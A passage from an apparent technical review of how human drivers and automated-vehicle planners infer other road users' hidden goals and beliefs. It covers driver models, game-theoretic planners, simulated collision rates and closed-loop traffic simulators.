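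The last kind is a *wrong second-order belief*, a mistake about what the other driver believes. Suppose the planner is 90% sure, correctly, that the oncoming car is going straight. It also assumes that the driver has seen its turn signal, understands that it is turning now, and is 95% likely to slow down and let it through. The planner therefore estimates the probability that the car arrives at full speed as $0.9\times0.05$, or 4.5%, almost the same figure that caused the trouble in the first row. If the driver thinks the ego vehicle is going to wait, the two collide even though the planner was right about the destination. The planner's software may not explicitly represent the other driver's beliefs. A fixed rule that oncoming cars give way to a vehicle already in the junction contains the same assumption.

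### Expectation and surprise in human drivers

Human drivers don't do this arithmetic, but they do start with expectations and take time to give them up. That time is hard to measure on the road. In a laboratory, timing starts when a light comes on, but a car that should give way may keep coming at a steady speed, which leaves no clear moment to start timing from.

In 2022 Engström and colleagues at Waymo proposed a way round this, which *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) summarises and builds on. They treat responding as updating a belief. Response time is measured from the first evidence that is surprising given what the driver expected, and the driver responds once enough surprising evidence has accumulated. Response times for two people watching the same car can therefore start at different moments if only one of them expected it to stop. On this account, a fixed reaction time for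 "the average driver" makes little sense.

The idea has also led to new measures of danger. The usual ones, such as time to collision, depend on distances and speeds. Mao (2026), in *Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics*, a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, notes that risk can also arise when other road users don't do what the ego vehicle expects. In the left-turn example, a car going straight and one about to turn off are in almost the same place after one second, but only one of them is dangerous.

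Researchers have used *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, to turn the same idea into a complete simulated driver. The theory holds that living things act to make their observations match what they expect and prefer. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) applies it to drivers who pass an object that hides part of the road and to drivers who divide their glances between the road and another task. The simulated driver slows down or looks up partly to get information.

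Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, extended the approach to emergencies. Their simulated driver estimates speeds from how large the other vehicle looks and how fast that size is growing. It imagines many possible futures for the other vehicle and checks its current plan against them. Futures in which the plan goes badly add to a running total of surprise, and the driver makes a new plan only when that total reaches a threshold.

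In one run, the car in front brakes hard, and the simulated driver takes 1.4 seconds to get its foot to the brake. It can't perceive the change for the first 0.6 seconds, which is less than half of the delay. It then needs another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to abandon its plan, and 0.2 seconds to move its foot.

If the simulated driver considered everything a vehicle could physically do, it would swerve away from every oncoming car, since any of them could cross the centre line. The researchers therefore use a prior that weights the imagined futures towards normal behaviour, such as staying in lane and giving way when the rules require it. This weighting weakens once the other vehicle breaks a rule.

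Schumann and colleagues tested this against drivers in a simulator study that Ziraldo and colleagues ran in Guelph, Canada. Each participant approached a junction on a green light while another car turned right, on red, into the participant's lane. In one version, the other car had been waiting at the stop line and pulled out about four seconds before the participant would have arrived. In the other, it never stopped, and came round the corner when the participant was about 1.5 seconds from the junction. Schumann and colleagues used only the first encounter of each of the 52 participants, because people began to expect the other car to turn after they had seen it happen once.

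Most drivers avoided the car that pulled out from rest, but many hit the one that never stopped. The simulated driver showed the same pattern, and its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones, although the researchers had not tuned it on this junction. About one in ten of the human drivers facing the car that never stopped hit it without visibly reacting. The simulated driver doesn't reproduce these collisions because it always has its eyes on the road.

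In both this example and the left-turn example, the crucial evidence is that the other car fails to slow down. This is not noticeable until the car would have to brake implausibly hard to slow down in time.

Schumann and colleagues then removed parts of the simulated driver one at a time. Without the bias towards expecting lawful behaviour, it reacted earlier at the junction and avoided nearly every collision. Without the accumulation of surprise, it avoided every collision with the car that never stopped. So the expectation that others will obey the rules, and some reluctance to abandon it, caused collisions in this model. But in ordinary traffic, where nobody breaks a rule, the version without the bias was unrealistically cautious, because it had to plan for everything the other vehicle could physically do. A driver with no such expectations would create a different danger by braking for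 cars that were never going to pull out.

This evidence is about a model, which may match human behaviour for the wrong reasons. The researchers set its parameters by hand to fit the first two scenarios, and the other vehicle follows a script and never reacts. Still, the model matched human behaviour at a junction they had not used for tuning, which is stronger support than most driver models have.

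A related simulation shows how small the difference is between a near miss and a crash. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about whether the model can represent anger and relief, but one of its scenarios is a plain violation of priority. The simulated driver is on the main road, 65 m from a crossing and approaching it at 10 m/s. A second car, within a few metres of the same distance from the crossing, approaches on a side road with a "give way" sign and never slows. After about three seconds, the driver starts to doubt that the other car will yield. At that point the second car could still have stopped with gentle braking of about 1.3 m/s². Two seconds later it would have needed about twice that.

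In some runs the simulated driver gave up its priority at about five seconds, braked and avoided the collision. In others it braked too late. The starting positions and speeds were the same, so the outcome depended on chance variation in what the driver perceived and imagined. The researchers didn't compare these runs with human data.

### When waiting is the right response

If late revision causes collisions, drivers should presumably react as early as possible. Head-on conflicts show why that is poor advice. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, put 64 British drivers in a simulator and let them drive normally for about 13 minutes at 40 mph. Then an oncoming car steered into their lane, 5.15 seconds before a collision would occur if nobody did anything. Each driver met this only once. The oncoming car followed one of three paths:

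| Path of the oncoming car | Escape route | Drivers who got past |
|---|---|---|
| Steep, right across the lane | Towards the centre of the road | 19 of 21 |
| Medium, straight at the driver | None that was clear | 3 of 22 |
| Shallow, staying near the centre line | Towards the kerb | 20 of 21 |

All three groups had the same amount of time. The drivers in the medium group did badly because they couldn't tell whether the car would carry on or return to its own lane. They could physically have escaped by steering towards the centre without braking, as the three successful drivers did. Two of those three then ran over the edge of the road while correcting. Across the study, drivers typically took between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds to brake or steer, which was most of the time they had.

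Johnson and colleagues warn that calling the 19 who crashed slow or indecisive is hindsight bias. Steering towards the centre was right because the oncoming car stayed in the wrong lane. If its driver had woken up and swerved back, the same manoeuvre would have led straight into it. In the simulations by Schumann and colleagues, a driver who was certain of the oncoming car's path responded sooner and never crashed. But that driver was certain only because the researchers had removed the doubt, and the same certainty could be fatal if the car took a different path.

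An older simulator study (Li, Rakotonirainy and Yan, 2019), reviewed by Johnson and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. In it, a car crossed the driver's lane from the opposite side. Drivers who swerved in the direction the car was moving began to steer after 1.4 seconds on average and typically collided. Those who steered the other way, behind the car, began after 3.4 seconds on average and all avoided a collision. The faster drivers had acted on their first guess about where the car was going. The comparison somewhat favors the slower drivers, because the car was programmed to keep crossing and drivers chose their own response instead of being assigned one.

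*Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), which combines simulator data with recordings of real driving, describes the pattern in these emergencies as stimulus, wait, response. Waiting is useful as long as the evidence improves faster than the room to maneuver shrinks. In the left-turn example, waiting stops being useful at about 1.5 seconds, a limit set by the ego vehicle's speed. For most drivers in the medium group, the evidence hadn't improved by the time they had to act.

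People may also be limited in how much they can think through in the time available. When Schumann and colleagues let their simulated driver consider ten times as many plans, its collision rate on the medium path fell from 82% to 52%. It still collided about half the time, which is roughly what one would expect if uncertainty about the other car caused many of the collisions.

### When the other driver is guessing too

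In all of those studies, the other car followed a fixed path, but in real traffic its driver also watches and adjusts. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had nine pairs of people drive at the same time on two roads that merged into one, shown in a simple top-down view. The drivers could accelerate and brake but not steer, and neither had the right of way. They wore headphones and sat with a screen between them, so they could communicate only through their cars' movements. Each pair drove 11 combinations of starting position and speed, ten times each. In every combination, the cars would collide if both drivers held their speed.

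Out of 990 trials, 28 ended in a collision. The most collisions, 5 in 90 trials, happened when neither car had an advantage in position or speed. Drivers also took longest to get off a collision course in those trials. With so few collisions, the count could easily have been three or eight, but the longer delay fits with it. Where one car was clearly ahead, both drivers could guess from the start who would go first.

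Both drivers were heading for the same piece of road, so each had to guess only whether the other would yield. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well people predict exits and turns, but it does show the chain operating between two people. The drivers also picked an acceleration, held it, and changed it at a few distinct moments, so their visible behaviour could lag behind their decisions.

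The companion paper, *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), describes a pair of simulated drivers built to reproduce this. Each has a plan for itself and a probabilistic belief about where the other car will be, based on that car's position, speed and acceleration. The belief becomes more spread out if the other car behaves inconsistently. Each driver computes the chance of a collision from its plan and its belief, and keeps to its plan unless that chance exceeds a personal limit. The simulated drivers had 29 collisions in 990 trials. The researchers had fitted the limits to the same nine pairs, so the closeness to 28 isn't independent confirmation.

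In one failure in the simulation, the left driver accelerated as if to go first, so the right driver braked. The left driver then switched strategy and braked too. With both cars slowing towards the same point, the only safe option was for the left one to stop completely. The right driver's belief that the left driver would go first was correct when it formed, but became wrong when the left driver switched. Human drivers made similar switches, which led to either a collision or milder fluctuations in speed, but none came to a standstill.

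At the start, the right driver had the correct possibilities, a fair prior and a sound understanding of what acceleration means, so none of the five kinds of error quite applies. The error is slow revision, which occurs later, when the other driver's intention changes and the right driver keeps the old belief. A planner that treats a goal as fixed for the whole encounter can make the same error.

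The active-inference group also modeled two drivers who respond to each other. In *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), simulated drivers use traffic norms and each other's signals to settle who goes first. These cues reduce uncertainty and usually help, but relying on them can cause a collision if the other driver breaks the norm or gives a misleading signal, on purpose or not. For example, when a driver leaves a turn signal on by accident, others reasonably infer that the car will turn. The more strongly they trust turn signals, the longer they will take to recognize from the car's speed that it isn't turning.

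## Do vehicles collide less when they allow for what the other does not know?

When a driver leaves a turn signal on, someone may pull out in front of them, expecting them to turn. Unless the driver remembers the signal, they will think the other person was reckless rather than reasonably mistaken.

Planning is harder when neither driver knows the other's goals than when only one is uncertain. If the other driver knows the ego vehicle's goals, that driver's movements are noisy evidence of their own goals, which the ego vehicle's planner can try to infer. If the other driver is also guessing, their movements depend on that guess as well as on their own goals. A planner that ignores this will mistake the effects of a wrong guess for the driver's real goals or temperament.

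Wang, Ren and colleagues, in *Enabling Courteous Vehicle Interactions through Game-based and Dynamics-aware Intent Inference*, call this "double-blindness" and work through an example at a four-way junction. The automated car, M, is cautious, and the other car, H, is aggressive. Each chooses an acceleration between −2 (hard braking) and 3 (hard acceleration) in the model's units. Both cars start at a constant speed (an acceleration of 0), and M's planner has to infer from this what kind of driver H is.

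If the planner assumes that H knows M is cautious, its model predicts that an aggressive H would accelerate at 3 and a cautious H would either accelerate at 3 or brake at −1. H holds a steady speed, an acceleration of 0. This is closer to −1 than to 3, so the planner concludes that H is cautious, and M speeds up. M then alternates between accelerating and braking for about 0.8 seconds and has to brake hard just before the junction. If the planner allows for H being wrong about M, it can also explain the steady speed, because an aggressive driver who thinks M is aggressive too might well drive that way. M then slows down immediately.

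The example makes the method look a little better than it is, because the researchers, not H, chose the initial 0, so the planner reached the right conclusion partly by luck. The benefit was less clear in repeated simulations. Wang and colleagues ran 50 encounters for each pairing of types and averaged the probability that the planner gave to H's true type. When both cars were cautious, allowing for H's mistakes raised this average from 53% to 73%. In the other three pairings, the change ranged from a gain of ten percentage points to a loss of three, and chance could easily explain all three changes. With four comparisons, even the 20-point gain (p = 0.034) is only weak evidence.

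### Equilibria, and why studies approximate them

Game theorists use equilibria to predict what two people will do when each is reacting to the other. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of plans, one per player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own plan. At a junction without signs, "A goes and B waits" is one equilibrium and "B goes and A waits" is another. If the drivers have different equilibria in mind, both may go.

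When players have hidden types, the equilibrium has to include their beliefs. In a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, each player's plan is the best one given their beliefs, and those beliefs follow from what they have seen, given everybody's plans. Plans and beliefs therefore depend on each other. What a car reveals by creeping forward depends on which types of driver would do so, which depends on what each type expects other drivers to conclude from it. So a solver has to work out plans and beliefs together, for every position and speed and every belief the players might hold.

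Chen and colleagues noted in 2020 that no general algorithm lets a vehicle allow for what the other does not know. At that time, researchers had demonstrated solutions only for two players and two moves, whereas a three-second crossing simulated in steps of 0.05 seconds has sixty moves. Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues (2023), in *Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints*, add that nobody has proved that a solution exists for cars that move continuously, must not collide and have partly conflicting aims.

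Many studies therefore use a two-step shortcut. The planner first estimates the other driver's private parameters from their behaviour so far, then plans as though the estimate were true, using an equilibrium of the easier game in which everybody's type is public. Engineers can solve the easier game in advance for each combination of types. However, the planner does not account for how its next movement will change the other driver's beliefs, so it never deliberately signals anything.

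### Two cars that share a wrong belief

Chen and colleagues used this shortcut to find out when it matters whether a planner allows for the other driver's mistakes. Two cars approach an uncontrolled junction on crossing roads at 18 m/s (about 40 mph). They can brake or accelerate but not steer. Each loses points for changing speed and far more for being in the junction at the same time as the other. Each car is either aggressive or cautious, and a cautious car treats the danger zone as starting two car widths earlier.

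To use a movement as evidence, the method assumes that drivers usually choose what is best for them:

$$p(u_i\mid x;\beta)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\lambda_i\,Q_i(x,u;\theta)\big)$$

Here $Q_i$ is how well driver $i$ can expect to do after the actions $u$ in situation $x$, and $\lambda_i$ is how consistently the driver picks the best action. The symbol $\theta$ covers the aggressiveness of both drivers, because the best move for one depends on whether the other will give way, and $\beta$ combines $\theta$ with both drivers' consistency. Each driver's aggressiveness and consistency can take two values, which gives 16 combinations, and the two cars start with the same probabilities for all of them.

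Chen and colleagues compared two ways of turning these probabilities into an estimate:

$$\hat\beta=\arg\max_{\beta}\;p_k(\beta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde\beta_{-i}=\arg\max_{\beta_{-i}}\;p_k(\beta_{-i}\mid\beta_i^{*})$$

The left-hand rule, called *empathetic*, picks the most likely of the 16 combinations, even if that combination has the car's own type wrong, so it allows for the other driver being mistaken about the car. The right-hand rule fixes the car's own type at its true value $\beta_i^{*}$ and picks the other driver's most likely type, as if the other driver already knew that value. Under both rules, the car then drives according to its own true type.

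Chen and colleagues ran each rule with a right and a wrong shared prior. In the wrong cases, both cars were aggressive but began with an 80% belief that the other was cautious, or the reverse. The empathetic cars had higher combined scores in these cases. They tended to adopt the correct policy when they were the car further back, while the non-empathetic cars never adopted it. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the leading car's movements reveal more. If it barely accelerates despite a possible close pass, it probably doesn't mind close passes. When the shared prior was right, the choice of rule made little difference.

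They tested a weak hypothesis, that the empathetic cars would score higher from at least one set of starting positions. They interpret the higher scores as fewer collisions, which is reasonable given the size of the collision penalty, but they did not report how many collisions occurred, only scores and trajectories.

### Collisions with a right and a wrong prior

Zhang and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, later supplied the counts for almost the same junction. They mainly studied how to train neural networks to estimate $Q$-like values quickly. These values change abruptly at the boundary where a collision becomes unavoidable, and a network that smooths out the change can cause a car to cross it. For the tests with hidden types, they used a "supervised" network, which was trained on solved crossings, and a "hybrid" network, which was also trained on the equations that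 the solutions must satisfy.

The table shows the percentage of crossings that ended in a collision. Every crossing started from a position where the exact solution avoids a collision when the types are known.

| Shared prior | True types | Hybrid, empathetic | Hybrid, not empathetic | Supervised, empathetic | Supervised, not empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | Both aggressive | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
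| Both cautious | Both cautious | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Both aggressive | Both cautious | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Both cautious | Both aggressive | 2.00 | 2.67 | 8.00 | 4.00 |

With the hybrid network, wrong priors led to more collisions than right ones, and empathy removed about a quarter of them, lowering the rate from 2.67% to 2.00%. The researchers describe 600 test positions per pairing, which would make the difference four collisions. But every rate in the table is a multiple of one in 150, so each may come from only 150 tests, and the difference may be a single collision.

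With the supervised network, by contrast, two cautious cars that correctly believed each other cautious collided in 6.67% of crossings, more often than when they wrongly believed each other aggressive. When two aggressive cars believed each other cautious, empathy raised the collision rate from 4% to 8%. Mistaken beliefs can't explain the 6.67%, because the cars' initial beliefs were correct and both estimation rules produced the same figure. Most of those collisions must come from the network's errors in computing what to do.

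In tests where each car knew the other's type, the hybrid network still caused collisions in 1.33% of crossings between two cautious cars, and in 3.5% when one car was cautious and the other aggressive. A network trained on the equations alone, without solved examples, collided in more than 80%. A simulated collision is therefore evidence of a belief error only if the same solver avoids collisions when it has full information.

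### Modelling what the other car has learned

Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, ran that check by simulating 300 encounters at a junction between two cars that could only brake or accelerate. Each car's private parameter was again its aggressiveness, drawn at random from a continuous range. Each encounter lasted five seconds, and the cars updated their estimates every tenth of a second.

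In the baseline, each car assumes that the other already knows its aggressiveness. Car $i$ predicts what car $j$ will do, compares this with what car $j$ does, and corrects its estimate $\hat\theta^{\,j}$ to shrink the error. Soltanian and Zhang's method changes one term in this update:

$$h\big(\hat\theta^{\,j}_t,\;\theta^{\,i},\;a^{\,j}_t,\;s_t\big)\quad\text{becomes}\quad h\big(\hat\theta^{\,j}_t,\;\hat\theta^{\,i}_t,\;a^{\,j}_t,\;s_t\big)$$

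where $h$ is the learning rule, $a^{\,j}_t$ the other car's action and $s_t$ the positions and speeds. Car $i$ replaces its own true aggressiveness $\theta^{\,i}$ with $\hat\theta^{\,i}_t$, the value that car $j$ has probably inferred by now. To do this, it has to run the other car's learning process alongside its own.

In a third version, the cars also act to reveal their aims. Each car adds the term $\eta(\hat\theta^{\,i}_{t+1}-\theta^{\,i})^2$ to the function it minimises, which penalises any movement that would leave the other car with a wrong estimate of its aims. The weight $\eta$ determines how much comfort or speed the car will give up to make its aims clear.

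| What the cars know or assume | Collisions in 300 encounters |
|---|---|
| Each knows the other's aggressiveness | 0 |
| Each assumes the other knows its own | 12 |
| Each models what the other has learned | 4 |
| The same, and each acts to reveal itself, $\eta=0.1$ | 1 |
| The same, $\eta=1$ | 0 |
| The same, $\eta=10$ | 0 |

The cars never collided when nothing was hidden (first row), so the solver can handle these encounters, and the 12 collisions came from missing information or the way the cars handled it. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that wrong assumptions about what the other knows can lead to collisions. The improvement from 12 to 4 is less certain. If the two methods were equally good and the runs independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in thirteen. Soltanian and Zhang attribute the remaining four collisions to the time the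 cars need to learn, the same slow revision that caused trouble in the left-turn example.

Revealing one's aims seems to help most, probably because it shortens the period in which the other car relies on its prior. But movement can also mislead. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, a planner that anticipated the other car's reactions and put no weight on courtesy drove as if it were aggressive so that the other car would yield. Soltanian and Zhang's cars reveal their aims accurately because of the penalty.

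The method also requires each car to know the other's learning rule and initial estimates, which a real driver can't supply. Two vehicles running the same manufacturer's software might meet this requirement. Soltanian and Zhang acknowledge that people may not, and leave learning how the other party learns to future work.

### Planning for several intentions at once

A planner can model the other driver's beliefs less exactly and still avoid relying on a single guess. Huang and colleagues' 2024 planner gives each vehicle a short list of possible intentions and a set of candidate paths for each intention. A solver then simulates the resulting game thousands of times, increasingly choosing actions that would have worked better in earlier plays. The result is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which assigns probabilities to combinations of the vehicles' plans so that no vehicle would gain, on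 average, by committing beforehand to a different plan. It is a looser condition than Nash equilibrium. Each time the vehicles move, the planner updates its belief and solves the game again.

In the left-turn test, the ego vehicle and the other drivers don't know each other's goals. The ego vehicle's goal is always to turn left, but the solver also has to work out what the vehicle would do if it were going straight, because the other drivers can't rule that out.

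The researchers compared this planner, which allows for several intentions, with one that treats the encounter as a game of complete information. The complete-information planner computes one equilibrium and plans as if the other cars will follow it. It collided in four of eight runs of a merge onto a main road and in 15 of 40 runs of an unprotected left turn. The planner with several intentions had no collisions in either. In one of the failures, a car in the target lane was 2 m behind the ego vehicle and going at the same speed. The complete-information planner predicted that the car would let the ego vehicle in, but the car accelerated.

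This is a large difference, though the baseline was easy to beat because it doesn't allow for other drivers having different intentions. The runs also repeat only four merging and eight left-turn set-ups. The better planner was safer but braked or accelerated harder in the merge, with peaks averaging 5.2 m/s² against 3.2 m/s² for the baseline. It slowed down at first in every merging set-up and sped up again only when it had high confidence that the car behind would yield.

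A tougher comparison is with a planner that considers several intentions but acts only on the most likely one. In *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe an automated vehicle that gives a 51% chance that two other cars approaching a junction will drive slowly and a 49% chance that they will drive fast. A planner that acts only on the slow case tries to cross ahead of both cars and collides when they drive fast.

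The 2025 method weighs both possibilities by treating every possible type of every car as a separate player, so a car that may be fast or slow becomes two players. The ego vehicle keeps its distance from each player in proportion to the probability of that type. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting game reduces to a single optimisation problem, which a computer can solve in a fraction of a second. An older general-purpose game solver took over ten minutes with nine types in total. One condition is that any two types assign the same penalty to being near each other. The shortcut therefore can't represent an encounter in which one driver minds a close pass more than the other does, which is the difference that Chen and colleagues studied.

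They then ran 500 simulations of each of two scenarios, with and without updating the belief as evidence came in. The table gives the average closest distance between the ego vehicle and the other cars.

| Planner | Junction | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest intention, no updating | 2.39 m | 2.12 m |
| All intentions, no updating | 2.83 m | 2.35 m |
| Likeliest intention, updating | 2.87 m | 2.20 m |
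| All intentions, updating | 2.95 m | 2.32 m |

At the junction, a planner that kept revising a single best guess left about as much room as one that weighed all the possibilities but never revised them. Doing both added only a few centimetres. In the merge, weighing the possibilities mattered more than revising them. Average distance is an imperfect measure of safety, since a planner could improve it by leaving extra room in easy encounters and still collide in hard ones. The method also ran in real time on small robots, taking about 0.05 seconds per plan, but they travelled at only about 0.15 m/s, so the test is weak evidence of how it would perform in road traffic.

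*Driving is a Game*, from December 2025, brings the approach closer to ordinary automated-driving software. A trained prediction model lists possible paths for each nearby car, and a planner proposes paths for the ego vehicle. The algorithm then goes through the vehicles in turn, including the ego vehicle, and updates the weights on each one's paths in response to the others' weights. Each update changes a path's weight $w$ to $w\,e^{cR}$, where $R$ scores the path on collision avoidance, progress and comfort. After a fixed number of rounds, the ego vehicle has a plan that accounts for how others may react to it, such as by making room when it edges towards their lane.

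Other vehicles may not make room. The factor $c$, which is meant to limit this risk, is the probability that a car's actual movement fits the reactions the game predicted better than it fits the original forecast. If a bus that should be yielding holds its speed, $c$ falls and the planner relies more on the forecast, which assumes no such cooperation. This protects against overestimating the ego vehicle's influence, but it won't help if the forecast is wrong in the same way.

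*Driving is a Game* reports that its planner scored 11% better than the best existing planners on the lane-change scenarios in interPlan, a benchmark of situations that require interaction. The planner also beat them on the more routine scenarios of nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded driving. These planners are stronger baselines than those in the 2024 study. But the benchmark scores cover driving as a whole, including progress, so the 11% isn't a reduction in collisions.

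### What the simulated drivers leave out

No human drove in any of these experiments. The other cars mostly followed the kind of rules the planner assumed, with types taken from the planner's own list. In Huang and colleagues' 2024 tests, the other cars played the same Bayesian game as the ego vehicle. In the 2025 tests, they knew everyone's intentions, including the ego vehicle's, so only the ego vehicle had to plan without knowing the others' intentions. The method can also handle cases where neither side knows.

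A real driver will sometimes do something that isn't on the list, and will also make decisions at a different pace. Chen and colleagues' cars treat each 0.05-second step as a fresh choice by the other driver, but the people Siebinga and colleagues observed merging in a simulator picked an acceleration and held it for a while. A planner that updates every 0.05 seconds would count one such decision many times and quickly become overconfident about what it meant.

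The vehicles are simple too. In the collision counts by Zhang and colleagues and by Soltanian and Zhang, two cars move along fixed lines and each is given the other's braking ability. Wang and colleagues show how a collision can happen without that information. Their car M meets a heavy vehicle with a tenth of the acceleration and braking power that M's planner assumes. The heavy vehicle accelerates as hard as it can, but because the planner expects much stronger acceleration, it wrongly infers that the driver is about to give way. M goes ahead and the two collide.

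In the junction experiments by Chen and colleagues, by Zhang and colleagues and by Soltanian and Zhang, both cars are plainly going straight across, and each driver hides how aggressive they are. Evidence about hidden destinations is thinner. Huang and colleagues' 2024 left-turn test does include them, because another car may be turning or going straight. Soltanian and Zhang also have one example outside traffic, in which two controllers share a simulated lunar lander, one setting its tilt and the other its thrust. One knows only how far across the landing point is and the other only how high. They landed in the wrong place when each assumed that the other knew the whole target, and came much closer when each modelled the other's learning. This suggests that the same reasoning applies to destinations, but the two controllers wanted the same result, unlike two drivers competing for a gap.

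The percentages also shouldn't be read as crash rates for everyday driving. Zhang and colleagues chose to start both cars at similar distances from the junction because collisions and near misses happen in those cases. The percentages are useful for comparing methods that faced the same encounters.

### Planning for everything the other car could do

A planner doesn't need a model of the other driver if it prepares for every movement the other car could physically make. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual way to do this, which treats the encounter as a *zero-sum* game, where the other driver gains exactly what the automated vehicle loses. The solver finds every situation in which an opponent trying to cause a crash could succeed, and the planner avoids them all.

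This approach needs no prior and no list of intentions, so none of the belief errors can arise. If the limits on the other car's acceleration and steering are right, and the ego vehicle starts from a safe position, the planner is safe even when it would have guessed the other driver's goal wrong. But other drivers rarely try to hit anyone, and preparing for the possibility takes a lot of road space.

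Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car waiting to turn left needs four seconds to pull away and clear the oncoming lane. Cars come along that lane at 15 m/s (34 mph), one every five seconds, so they are 75 m apart. If they hold their speed, every gap is a second longer than the turn needs. But a driver who accelerated at 3 m/s² would cover 84 m in those four seconds and reach the turning car. To do this, the driver would have to reach 60 mph and ignore a car in plain view. A planner that allows for this will refuse every gap until the traffic thins out.

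Roboticists call the extreme version the *frozen robot* problem. With enough people or cars around, every path is unsafe under some possible movement, so the planner can't choose any. Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that this can also happen to planners that use ordinary predictions, if they treat other cars as moving objects that won't react. A merging car may find no gap because its predictions don't include anyone slowing down to make one. Weighing intentions by their probability and allowing for reactions can make going the better choice.

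Waiting also has risks. When a car has a clear gap in front of it, the driver behind may expect it to move, which may explain some of the rear-end crashes on Uber's list.

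## How can a simulation represent road users whose goals are hidden?

The simulated drivers in those experiments mostly moved along fixed lines, a few cars at a time. To test a planner on a whole street, engineers need dozens of road users who turn, change lanes and cross the road for their own reasons. The easiest way to get them is to drive a car with sensors around a city, record how everyone nearby moves, and replay those movements around the planner in a simulator.

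Replaying recorded traffic hides people's goals, since the planner can't know where a recorded car is about to go, but recorded cars don't react. If the planner brakes where the original driver kept going, the car behind drives into it. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that any departure from the recorded movements breaks the interaction. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that its driving software had 15 collisions when tested on nuPlan. In four of them, a pedestrian who couldn't react walked into the car after it had stopped or while it was trying to get out of the way.

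Most recordings also contain little interaction. Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, scored the scenes in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and found significant interaction in fewer than 10% of them. For each scene, they replaced the ego vehicle's recent movement with other plausible movements and used a prediction model to see how much the forecasts for other road users changed. If the forecasts hardly changed, the others weren't responding to the ego vehicle. The best version of the score had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with human judgements, as estimated by a model trained on five people's choices. Simple measures such as the distance to the nearest car stayed below 0.3. The 10% figure depends on the cutoff chosen for a continuous score, but a planner could clearly do well on most of these scenes without predicting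 anyone's reactions.

The usual alternative is a car-following rule. The most common, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), gives each car a desired gap to the car in front:

$$s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $\Delta v$ is how fast it is closing on the car in front, $s_0$ is the gap at standstill, $T$ is a time headway, and $a$ and $b$ are comfortable rates of acceleration and braking. With $s_0=2$ m, $T=1.9$ s, $a=1.5$ m/s² and $b=2$ m/s², the desired gap for a car travelling at 15 m/s is about 30 m if it is matching the speed of the car in front, and 52 m if it is closing at 5 m/s. The formula doesn't include where either car is going, so a car in the next lane with its turn signal on has no effect until the simulator counts it as the car in front.

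Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA still typically rely on simple rules or replay. Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, can combine the two by having other cars follow their recorded paths while the IDM sets their speed. The software that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. They attribute 56% of these to rule-driven cars that, for example, swerved into the tested car, and another 42% to scenes that began with the tested car already in a collision, typically with a pedestrian. They blame their own software for only five. They were judging their own work, but the raw count mostly reflects faults in the simulated traffic.

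### What to hide, and from whom

A useful test needs a *closed-loop simulation*, in which the planner and the other agents keep reacting to each other's movements. Its designers have to decide what to hide about each agent from the others. This can be a goal position, an intended manoeuvre such as a left turn, or a preference such as how much weight the agent gives to avoiding collisions.

Simulation designers also have to decide who knows each road user's goal. The goals need to be hidden from the planner and also from the other simulated drivers, who are easy to forget. If the simulated drivers know each other's goals, they will resolve their conflicts too smoothly, and only the planner will have to guess. In the Mountain View collision, the bus driver probably had to guess too.

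A simulated road user may have an explicit belief about other road users' goals, or it may simply react to what it observes. A reactive agent can still behave as if it held a wrong belief. For example, if it learned from drivers who expected oncoming cars to go straight, it may wait for one that is about to turn off. But it stores no probabilities that a researcher can check afterwards, so it's hard to tell whether an error came from a misjudged goal or a badly trained network.

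### How ProSim turns a goal into movement

Mondelli and colleagues use a simulator called ProSim, introduced in *Promptable Closed-loop Traffic Simulation* (2024). It learned to drive by imitating about 480,000 recorded scenes from Waymo's dataset, with extra penalties for hitting other agents or leaving the road. A user can steer any agent with a *goal prompt*, a target position for the agent to reach.

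ProSim's first network encodes the map and the last 1.1 seconds of every agent's movement as lists of numbers, called tokens. A second network, the generator, combines this scene with the prompts and produces one *policy token* for each agent, which determines how that agent will drive. A third network, the policy, runs separately for each agent. It takes the agent's policy token, the map and the movements of all agents so far, and outputs the agent's next second of driving in ten steps. The simulator then updates every agent's position and runs the policy again, until the eight-second scene ends.

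Mondelli and colleagues test a planner by letting ProSim move every agent, including the ego vehicle, and then replacing the ego vehicle's movement with the one the planner chose. The simulated drivers then respond to where the ego vehicle actually goes.

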